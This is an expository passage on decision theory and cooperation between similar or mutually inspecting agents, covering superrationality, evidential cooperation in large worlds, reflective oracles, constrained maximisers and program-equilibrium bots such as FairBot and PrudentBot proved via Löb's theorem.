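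A high rate of agreement is not enough to make this difference large, because two agents can behave alike for years without either one's choice having any bearing on the other's. Suppose nine people in ten defect and the rest cooperate, whatever anyone else does. A defector will find that 90 per cent of the people she meets make the same move as she does, but they would still defect if she cooperated. Cooperating is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to her, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

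### The formula for FDT

Functional decision theory makes the dependence between the two choices explicit. We can write its rule as

$$FDT(P, G, x) = \arg\max_{a}\; E\big[\,U \mid do\big(FDT(P, G, x) = a\big)\big]$$

Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *x* is what it has observed, and *G* is its map of what depends on what, including which other systems compute the same function. The "do" means setting something to a value directly and working out what changes as a result. For each action *a*, the agent supposes that this function, given these inputs, outputs *a*, and works out the consequences everywhere that output matters. It then picks the action with the best result.

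CDT uses a formula of the same form but sets only the agent's own act, so a twin's move stays unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why FDT links the two moves by comparing the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which can give the same answer to the same sum even if their designs differ. If one calculator might be faulty, the link is weaker but still exists.

The probability of a match therefore means different things in EDT and FDT. An EDT agent counts any correlation that remains after accounting for everything it knows. An FDT agent counts a correlation only if it arises because the other player computes the same function, or a model of it. If the other player does so with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin, the two moves match with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is 0.75 when *q* is one half. For an exact copy, *q* is 1, but nobody has a method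 for calculating *q* for a stranger with a different kind of brain, because this would require the general account of logical counterfactuals that FDT still lacks.

CDT can recommend similar cooperation in one kind of case. If a CDT agent learns that it will be copied tonight and play against the copies tomorrow, it will want to bind itself to cooperate before it is copied, because this will cause the copies to cooperate too. Oesterheld points out that the commitment doesn't extend to agents that already exist, since a CDT agent can't cause them to do anything by binding itself. Many decision theorists accept that a rational agent would defect even against its own copy, and reject FDT partly for that reason.

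### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried a game of this kind on twenty friends and colleagues, and wrote about it in *Scientific American* in 1983. In Oesterheld's simplified version, each player receives a letter and must reply with C or D without consulting the others. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players 2 dollars, and replying D gives the sender 5 dollars. Each player gets 38 dollars if everyone sends C, but only 5 if everyone sends D. Yet whatever the others do, a player is 5 dollars better off sending D. The players also learn from the letter that the organiser picked them all for their rationality.

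Hofstadter argued that rational players work out their answer rather than choose it, as schoolchildren do with long division, so they all arrive at the same one. Therefore either everyone will send C or everyone will send D, and since 38 is more than 5, the rational answer is C. He called this superrationality. Oesterheld explains that "super" refers to inclusiveness, as in "superorganism", not to extraordinary powers of reasoning.

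A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) can agree that all rational players reach the same answer and insist that the answer is to defect, so common rationality alone doesn't settle whether to cooperate. Oesterheld prefers to argue from the similarity of the players' decision algorithms. He considers this argument more rigorous, and it doesn't require an organiser to vouch for everyone's rationality.

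Hofstadter's players mostly disappointed him. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, some of them for reasons unrelated to his argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh came closer to the argument by assuming that the others thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he concluded that about a third of them would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would earn him roughly three times as much, and defected. Hofstadter thought Buresh's mistake was to treat the one third as fixed. If the others really thought as Buresh did, they would all have done the same calculation and defected too.

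Thinking alike can also be a handicap when agents need to act differently. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, which Oesterheld adapts, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars each to those who send her a telegram, provided that exactly five of the twenty players do so. Players who all make the same move can't win. Their best option is to each send a telegram with probability 1/4, which gives them about a 20 per cent chance that exactly five arrive. If the letters they received were numbered from 1 to 20, the players could use that difference to divide up the roles. They could all follow the rule that numbers 1 to 5 reply, and would be certain to win.

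### Drescher and the Golden Rule

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, bases an account of morality on this kind of reasoning in his book *Good and Real* (2006). He holds that an act can be a means to an end without causing it, as taking one box is a means to getting the million in Newcomb's problem. Other people's choices about how to treat me are much like my choices about how to treat them. If I decide to treat others as I would like them to treat me, people who reason as I do will decide likewise, and I will benefit. So even an egoist has a reason to follow something like the Golden Rule. Drescher calls this mechanism subjunctive reciprocity and presents it as a way to derive "ought" from "is".

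Agents that reason alike can benefit from cooperating even when they can't repay those who help them. Oesterheld illustrates this with six players in a ring, each of whom can give 5 dollars to the next player or keep 2, so nobody can repay the player who gives to her. If all six decide alike, giving earns each of them 5 dollars and keeping earns them 2. Ordinary reciprocity could also sustain giving in a ring if they played many times and punished those who kept the money, but a single player who failed to pass on the punishment would break the chain. Subjunctive reciprocity works in a single round, whatever the size of the ring.

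A player cannot exploit the argument by making an exception for himself. Suppose Dennis decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He would do very well if everyone adopted it. But he chose it because it favours him, and the same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to exempt Dana instead. He can therefore expect the others to exempt themselves, and if every player does so, they all defect.

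This resembles Kant's requirement that we act only on maxims that we could will everyone to follow, and it has a similar difficulty. Any act falls under many descriptions, and Kantians have long disputed which one is the maxim. Here we must decide which description of Dennis's reasoning the other players share. Oesterheld thinks this question, unlike Kant's, would have a definite answer if we had a complete decision theory and a complete account of how an agent embedded in the world should form beliefs. Until then, he relies on intuition. People are fairly good at choosing the right description in simple cases. For example, if Anna bandages her wounded right arm, nobody expects Bob, who has a wounded left arm, to bandage his right one.

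### Cooperation across a large universe

Drescher applies the argument to everyday life. Oesterheld thinks it matters little there, because people on Earth are rarely similar enough and reciprocity (returning favours and punishing cheats) already gives them good reasons to cooperate. He applies the argument to the whole universe instead. Several theories in physics imply that the universe extends far beyond what we can observe, and it probably contains a huge number of civilisations that we will never contact. Some of their members presumably think about problems like Hofstadter's as we do. People now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

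Someone who cares only about reducing suffering may live where there is hardly any left to reduce. She can add 1 to her own utility by removing a little more, or add 100 to the utility of distant agents with other values by helping to build a society full of art and science. Far away, someone who cares only about art lives among splendid works and a great deal of misery, and could relieve the misery with little sacrifice. Neither will ever hear of the other, but if they reason alike, each does better when both help than when neither does.

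Oesterheld does a rough calculation for a case in which *n* agents all decide alike. Each can add *b*<sub>own</sub> to its own utility, or *b*<sub>other</sub> to the utility of each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*. If they all help, a given agent can expect *n* × *k*/*n* = *k* agents to pick it, so helping is better when *k* × *b*<sub>other</sub> is greater than *b*<sub>own</sub>. If *k* is 1, an agent should therefore give its own values no priority and help a stranger whenever it can do even slightly more for the stranger than for itself. He admits that the assumptions of perfect symmetry and correlation are unrealistic.

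Weaker correlations might be enough, because there are so many agents. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of them don't correlate with us, but a billion do, and that if we cooperate, each of these is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. Then we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if we do. Some agents might be inclined to do the opposite of what we do, but the harm this can cause is limited. Among *n* agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is almost zero for large *n*. This is because two agents who both do the opposite of a third must make the same choice.

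The weak point is the 1 per cent figure, which nobody has measured. If the true figure were zero, multiplying it by a billion would still give zero. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group where some of this work took place, keeps a list of publications on the subject. CLR's *Overview* includes work from 2023 on parties in unequal positions and on whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs. The list has entries up to 2025, but CLR says ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

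### The compromise utility function

Helping distant agents is simple when everyone faces the same choice, but in general their opportunities and goals will differ. Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperating agents act as if they had a single new utility function,

$$u^* = \lambda_1 u_1 + \lambda_2 u_2 + \dots + \lambda_n u_n$$

where each *u* is one agent's original utility function and each λ is its weight. The weighted sum follows from a theorem of Harsanyi's, given the condition that if every agent likes one gamble at least as much as another, then the compromise must too. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on itself. Oesterheld argues against doing so. An agent biased towards its own values would refuse to give up some benefit so that another agent could have a slightly larger one. Agents like it would also refuse, and all of them would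 be worse off. He therefore wants everyone to use the same impartial weights, chosen so that all gain equally, though he leaves open exactly how to measure the gains.

In one of his examples, two agents have a cake machine. The first likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the second likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The machine makes only one flavour, and they won't know which until tomorrow. Each can then press a button once, either to get some cake or to give the other agent 20 per cent more than that. If one portion of the less preferred flavour is worth 1 and the two flavours are equally likely, the payoffs are as follows, with the first agent's first.

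| What each agent does | Strawberry machine | Vanilla machine | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serves itself** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| **Serves the other** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.2, 2.4 | 1.8 |
| **Maximises the sum of both utilities** | 4.4, 0 | 0, 4.4 | 2.2 |

In the last row, all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour more. Neither agent cares about the other's enjoyment, but each can expect to get the most by acting as if it cared.

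To follow this plan, each agent has to know which flavour the other prefers. The general compromise also requires agents to know each other's preferences, since everyone's utility function appears in the sum. An agent that started with no interest in anybody else's values would therefore have a reason to learn about them without being told to. It would face the problem of telling a person's desires from their mistakes, without being able to watch that person. Oesterheld suggests using evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures develop to estimate what civilisations tend to value.

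One objection is that small errors in such an estimate could ruin the result. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile in this way. A mind that shared almost all of them but lacked our dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent experience. Oesterheld thinks that this would still be much better than a world full of suffering. He adds that a cooperating agent doesn't need to get one particular civilisation's values exactly right. If the values of evolved beings lie close together, a slightly mistaken attempt to serve one civilisation will serve another. But this doesn't help with errors of sign, because an agent that couldn't tell what people want from what they want to avoid wouldn't know whether it was helping.

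The compromise also depends on its members' original values. If humans build an AI that wants only paperclips and it joins the compromise, it adds a term for paperclips where an AI with human values would have added one for those values. Oesterheld concludes that giving an AI good values is as important as it would be without the compromise. If *m* equally powerful civilisations each build one AI that joins, each civilisation determines 1/*m* of what all *m* AIs pursue, which is as much influence as full control over one AI. He has some sympathy for the idea that AIs might give extra weight to the values of the beings who built them, but calls this an intuition for which he has no argument.

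### What the agents know

An agent that finds out what the others will do may lose its reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a player in Hofstadter's game taking her postcard to the post office, where a clerk with an excellent record of predicting replies tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so she defects. All the other players have heard similar news and made the same decision. If the clerk had told everyone that all the others would cooperate, they would have had just as good a reason to defect. The information is useful to each player, but they all end up poorer than if none of them had received it.

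People seem to behave somewhat as superrational reasoning would predict. In experiments by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that Oesterheld cites, 97 per cent of players defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84 per cent when they knew he had cooperated. When they didn't know, only 63 per cent defected. A desire to return favours would have made them most cooperative after learning that the other player had cooperated. Superrational reasoning would explain the pattern, but the usual explanation is that the players were confused.

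Language models suit such experiments because a researcher can run the same model twice. Two copies that both cooperate would prove little, since a model that has learned to be agreeable may cooperate with anyone. The researcher would need to compare how the model treats a copy with how it treats an unrelated program that cooperates equally often. Even then, the result would show how the model reasons, not whether it reasons well. If the model cooperates with a copy and does well, a defender of causal decision theory can reply that the copy would have cooperated even if the model had defected.

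Updateless decision theory offers a way round the problem of knowing too much. The player with the postcard would have done well to commit to cooperating before she spoke to the clerk, provided that the others reasoned likewise, and an updateless agent acts as if it had made that commitment. If the cake machine turns out to make vanilla, the first agent gets nothing from the agreement and could have had 1 by serving itself. An updateless agent still keeps to the agreement, because doing so looked best when the flavour was unknown.

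### Position and power

A difference in power can have the same effect as a piece of news. In another of Oesterheld's examples, each player in a long line can either give the next person 5 dollars or keep 2 dollars. If the players don't know their places, each almost certainly has someone in front, and giving is better. If they do know, the first player has nobody in front of her and keeps the money. The second can work this out, so he keeps his, and the same reasoning applies to each player after him, so nobody gives. An agent that knows it is the most powerful in the universe is in the first player's position. Only updatelessness would give it a reason to be generous, and it would need to have adopted the policy based on what it believed before it learned its rank.

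### Different goals

Differences in goals are less likely to undermine the correlation, since two agents can use the same decision theory to pursue different things. Oesterheld gives the example of Yudkowsky and the researcher Brian Tomasik, who agree that an agent should consider more than what its acts cause, but have very different values. Cooperation is most useful between agents who reason alike but want different things. If we correlated only with near-copies of ourselves, we would have little to trade, because they would mostly share our goals.

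Even so, agents with some goals have nothing to trade. A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples each have a hundred tons of steel. The queen can't make paperclips from any steel she turns into staples, and the king has the same problem in reverse, so neither gains from an exchange. We also can't help beings who care only about what happens to their own species if none of them live within our reach.

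The more serious problem is that the argument works for any goals. Oesterheld imagines twenty pure sadists playing Hofstadter's game for time to torture a slave, with each dollar replaced by an hour. Each gets 5 hours if they all defect and 38 if they all cooperate, so superrationality raises the total from 100 hours of torture to 760. The sadists treat one another well, but their victims are not players, and nothing the sadists decide gives the victims any more power over them.

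### Who is included

An agent gains from helping only those whose decisions correlate with its own, or at least from a policy of doing so. Oesterheld says the agent can safely exclude anyone who doesn't reason superrationally, because every superrational agent knows that this exclusion won't affect it. Excluding some superrational agents as well is risky, because an agent that looks for reasons to do so has evidence that others are looking for reasons to exclude it.

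The rule already excludes many people and animals. Oesterheld describes Alice, who follows CDT and would defect against her own copy, so nobody has a superrational reason to care what happens to her, however much she can suffer. In a survey of professional philosophers that he cites, about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Young children and most or all animals don't reason superrationally either. Oesterheld cares about all of them, but he says this concern comes from his values, not from superrationality.

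### Concern for others or a policy that pays

In some respects, a superrational agent would behave more like an altruist than like someone who returns favours. People who cooperate for their reputation have no reason to help when nobody is watching, and can sometimes get the benefits by pretending to cooperate. A superrational agent gains nothing from pretending, because agents who reason as it does would pretend too. It has to sincerely try to find out what others want and bring it about, including for those who can never return the help.

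But the agent still makes this effort for the sake of its original goal. Oesterheld compares it to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who knows that the authorities punish anyone who isn't a good Catholic. She would do best to behave as if she had purely Catholic values, but nobody would say that she had derived Catholicism from self-interest. He makes the same objection to Drescher. The argument starts from the "ought" that the agent should pursue whatever it already wants, and derives surprising advice about how to do so.

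An AI that had discovered superrational cooperation for itself could stop spending resources on the compromise if it learned that nobody else in the universe reasoned as it did. Oesterheld counts this as an advantage of letting the AI make the discovery. Someone who cared about other beings for their own sake would have no such reason to stop. An updateless agent might continue if its policy covered this case, but only because it had expected beforehand to gain from the policy.

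An agent could take updatelessness further by choosing its policy from a standpoint at which it didn't yet know its own values and might have turned out to be any of the agents concerned. It would then want a policy that was good for all of them, including those who reason badly, which would come much closer to impartial concern. But an agent that already knows what it wants has no obvious reason to adopt that standpoint, because it would have to give up some of what it wants for the sake of agents it might have been. Somebody would also still have to decide which agents it should imagine being, and how likely it was to have been each one.

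## Cooperation between agents that predict or inspect each other

Superrational cooperation works only between agents that reason alike, and nobody has a method for measuring how alike two agents are. An agent could instead try to predict what another mind will do, however that mind works, or read its code before deciding how to treat it. In researchers' formal models of these two approaches, idealised agents that predict each other perfectly can still defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, while programs that read each other's code can cooperate even if they have little else in common.

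### The difficulty of predicting an equal

The standard model of an ideal predictor is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and treats those with shorter programs as more likely. It revises these probabilities as it makes observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer program could do this exactly, so a world that contains AIXI is not among AIXI's own hypotheses. It can learn to predict simpler agents, but it has no accurate description of itself or of a rival with the same design.

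*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with the game Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. A cleverer method of prediction wouldn't help, because no pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If the first player is going to choose heads and the second predicts this, the second will choose tails, but then the first will predict that and choose tails too.

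Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. But game theorists start with a list of the players, whereas an idealised procedure has to predict other agents while treating them as ordinary parts of the world.

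### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult about things it couldn't compute for itself. Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle, *O*, which takes a program *M* and a probability *p* and reports whether *M* returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The program *M* may consult the oracle too, even about itself. The oracle must obey two conditions:

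$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1$$
$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may return 0 or 1 at random.

Letting the oracle answer at random in this last case prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could use the oracle to check whether the program itself is more likely than not to return 1, and then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle meets the conditions for every program at once.

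An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, needs only one query to choose between them. If its utilities lie between 0 and 1, it can write a program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{EU(1) - EU(0) + 1}{2}$$

and ask whether this is above one half, which is true only if action 1 is better. The program can simulate a world that contains other agents, who may be making the same kind of query about this one. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and this is how the players in Matching Pennies come to choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to it.

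In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents defect. Suppose action 1 is defecting and the payoffs are divided by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Defecting is better by 1/3 whatever the other player does, so the program returns 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. This is above one half, so both defect. Each knows exactly what the other will do, and more knowledge couldn't improve the outcome. They defect because Fallenstein and colleagues built them to follow causal decision theory, which treats even an exact copy's move as fixed.

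### Learning what others will do

These agents know what game they are in and who else is playing, which real agents have to learn from experience. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game will come to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, if each starts by giving positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

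This condition is hard to satisfy when the other players are learning too. A player's best strategy depends on her beliefs about the others, and it may be one they hadn't considered possible. If they add it to the strategies they consider, their own best strategies change, and may now be ones she hadn't considered. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that avoids this problem in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but switches permanently to defection as soon as the other player defects. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. This is no longer true if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

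Leike and colleagues found that a much larger set works, namely all the strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. This set includes every computable strategy and the best replies of agents that are uncertain which of these strategies they face. Such an agent can therefore learn about others as complex as itself.

The result may not hold when the players don't know the game, because a player may be convinced that any departure from her habits would lead to disaster, and so never find out that she is wrong. In one example, the first player in Matching Pennies endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the time and could win every time by sticking to heads, but neither player dares to experiment. Leike and colleagues solve this with agents that occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how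 likely they think it is, and act for a while as if it were true. These agents approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible. Leike and colleagues note that, with the small set of strategies above, two players will end up either cooperating or defecting for ever, depending on their initial beliefs. If each expects the other to cooperate until betrayed, a defector gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round. Cooperating is better if each round matters more than half as much as the one before it. But this is ordinary reciprocity, which relies on the other player's ability to retaliate. Both outcomes are also consistent with perfectly accurate predictions.

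Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repaired and extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Two of the colleagues, Leike and Taylor, also worked on the 2016 paper, which they now say did not correctly state or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new proof covers players who know the game but not one another's strategies, and who needn't know that the others are Bayesian. As in the earlier paper, the strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually come as close as we like to the right answer, though we can't tell when they are close enough.

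These improvements make the theory more secure but don't make the agents any kinder, since they still converge on Nash equilibria. The theory also assumes that all the players consult the same oracle, which is hard to justify. Suppose two drivers must each choose a side of the road. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, as is both driving on the right, and there is a reflective oracle for each. Giving the drivers a common oracle therefore already settles which side they will use.

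### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI and the agents above choose their own actions and predict only what happens in response. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, as evidential decision theory recommends, and it cooperates with its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

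This use of similarity follows from the preference for short programs. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to include the agent's code only once, while two unrelated agents need two pieces of code. An agent that favours simple universes therefore expects others to resemble it to some extent before it observes anything. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent always sees some connection between its own policy and the rest of the universe. As an alternative to reflective oracles, they also construct a new kind of predictor that can consistently model universes in which other agents use the same predictor.

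So the best possible predictors needn't defect, but cooperation here comes from a different decision theory and from similarity, not from better predictions. The theory doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge on a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs.

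Suppose an agent thinks that its partner would cooperate with probability 0.4 if it cooperated itself, and would certainly defect if it defected. If it looks only one round ahead, cooperating is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting is worth 1, so it defects. Its partner, an exact copy, also defects, as the agent expected. The 0.4 estimate is badly wrong, since a copy would have cooperated too, but neither agent will discover the mistake while both keep defecting. Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter equilibrium that accounts for how similar the agents really are, but their agents reach it only under further conditions.

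### Constrained maximisers

A causal decision theorist can't influence a move that the other player makes independently. But if the other player can see what kind of agent she is before moving, then the kind of agent she is can affect that move. Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from rationality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) relies on this.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that is best for him. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, even when he could gain by cheating them, and acts like a straightforward maximiser towards everyone else. If everybody's disposition is visible, constrained maximisers get a payoff of 2 when they meet each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while straightforward maximisers always get 1.

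People can't see each other's dispositions perfectly, but Gauthier thought they could guess better than chance. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and a straightforward maximiser manages to cheat one of them with probability *q*. In all other meetings, both sides defect. The expected payoffs are

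$$\text{constrained: } 1 + rp - (1-r)q$$
$$\text{straightforward: } 1 + 2rq$$

and it is better to be constrained when *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat. If only one person in ten is constrained, the ratio must be above 11. The argument therefore works best where most people already accept its conclusion.

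Critics have raised two further problems. First, they dispute Gauthier's inference that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts it leads to, since a person might benefit from seeming trustworthy and then do better still by cheating. Second, the definition of a constrained maximiser is circular. A constrained maximiser cooperates only if the other person will, so when two of them meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, and it isn't obvious that either will cooperate.

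### Programs that read each other

Both problems become easier to study if the agents are programs. A program's code stays the same after someone has read it, and we can work out exactly what two programs do when each depends on the other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's code as input and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

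In Tennenholtz's example of a cooperative equilibrium, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Even a causal decision theorist can recommend submitting this program if she expects the other player to submit it, because her choice of program affects what the other program does.

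However, the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two versions that differ by a single space will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot for this reason. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but then she would have to judge them herself. The program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but two programs that try this on each other will never finish.

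### Löb's theorem and FairBot

Barasz and colleagues' solution is a program they call FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program will do and about what PA itself can prove.

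If PA has no false theorems, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Without the theorem, it would seem just as consistent for both to find no proof and defect.

Write □φ for "PA can prove φ". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } PA \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } PA \vdash \varphi$$

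where the symbol ⊢ means "proves". We might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this only expresses confidence that whatever PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only when it can also prove φ itself. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out.

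The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if PA can prove ψ, then φ". Suppose that PA can prove ψ. Then PA can prove "if PA can prove ψ, then φ", and it can also prove that ψ is provable, so it can prove φ. By assumption, □φ → φ, so φ follows. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA can prove that if it can prove ψ, then φ. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so PA can prove ψ, and φ follows.

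Consider two FairBots, perhaps written by different programmers. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*, so □*B* → *A*. Similarly, □*A* → *B*.
2. If PA can prove "*A* and *B*", then it can prove each of them separately.
3. Therefore, if PA can prove "*A* and *B*", then *A* and *B* are both true.
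4. PA can carry out the first three steps itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "*A* and *B*".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it searches for, and both cooperate. This also answers the worry about Gauthier's circle, at least for agents that reason by proof. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft.

The outcome depends on what the program does by default. A program could instead cooperate unless it found a proof that its opponent would defect. If two copies of this program play each other, a proof that they defect would make them defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both copies defect.

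*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two FairBots are also an equilibrium. A player could gain only by getting 3, which requires defecting against a FairBot that cooperates, but FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot doesn't require its partner to use the same code or programming language. Two FairBots can cooperate even if one relies on a false axiom that contradicts the other's axioms, provided both can carry out the steps above.

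But FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. It defects against a program that cooperates at random 99 per cent of the time, and against one that always cooperates for reasons PA can't establish. It would also defect against a person, however kind, whose brain was too complicated to prove anything about.

### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

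For the second test, PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger system than PA, with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA can't prove that DefectBot will cooperate. Verifying this requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove about itself. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot can verify that FairBot passes the test, and the two cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with copies of itself.

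The table shows what each program on the left gets from each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program against each of these opponents. To do so, it has to consider how the opponent treats another program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this general type considers only how its opponent treats it, and cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it can't tell them apart.

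Peter Danielson had made a similar criticism of Gauthier in *Artificial Morality* (1992). Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with people who would cooperate whatever he did. Danielson argued that a rational agent would cooperate only when this was necessary to make the other cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital, but it hasn't. The payoffs make this a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, yet nobody thinks she should reciprocate by going out and spreading it. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict her behaviour and respond to it, or if she cared about viruses nearly as much as about her friends.

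The example works because viruses have no interests that most of us care about. PrudentBot would treat a trusting child the same way, since it tests only whether its opponent's cooperation is conditional. Whether this maximises the payoff doesn't settle whether it is a moral failing.

Even judged by payoffs, PrudentBot isn't the best program against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 2. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues hope to set such cases aside because nobody would expect to meet a TrollBot, but they have no formal definition of a reasonable opponent.

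### Limited computing power

FairBot as described must search infinitely many possible proofs before it can conclude that there is none. Andrew Critch removed this requirement in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016; revised journal version 2019). His FairBot checks only proofs up to some length *k*, and defects if it doesn't find one.

If *k* is too small for any proof to fit, two of these programs defect against each other. Critch proved that they cooperate when *k* is large enough. This is surprising because proving that the opponent cooperates seems to require following its whole search, and a record of that search would be much longer than *k*. The proof can instead use general facts about what happens if a search succeeds, so its length grows much more slowly than *k* and eventually fits within the limit. *Math for AI safety* reports that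 Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer.

A finite search can still take far too long to run. A faster alternative is ε-grounded FairBot, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and all the others copy it. If ε is 0.05, this takes about 20 levels of simulation on average. The program also cooperates with DefectBot 5 per cent of the time, which is a drawback. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and several that search for proofs can cooperate with one another.

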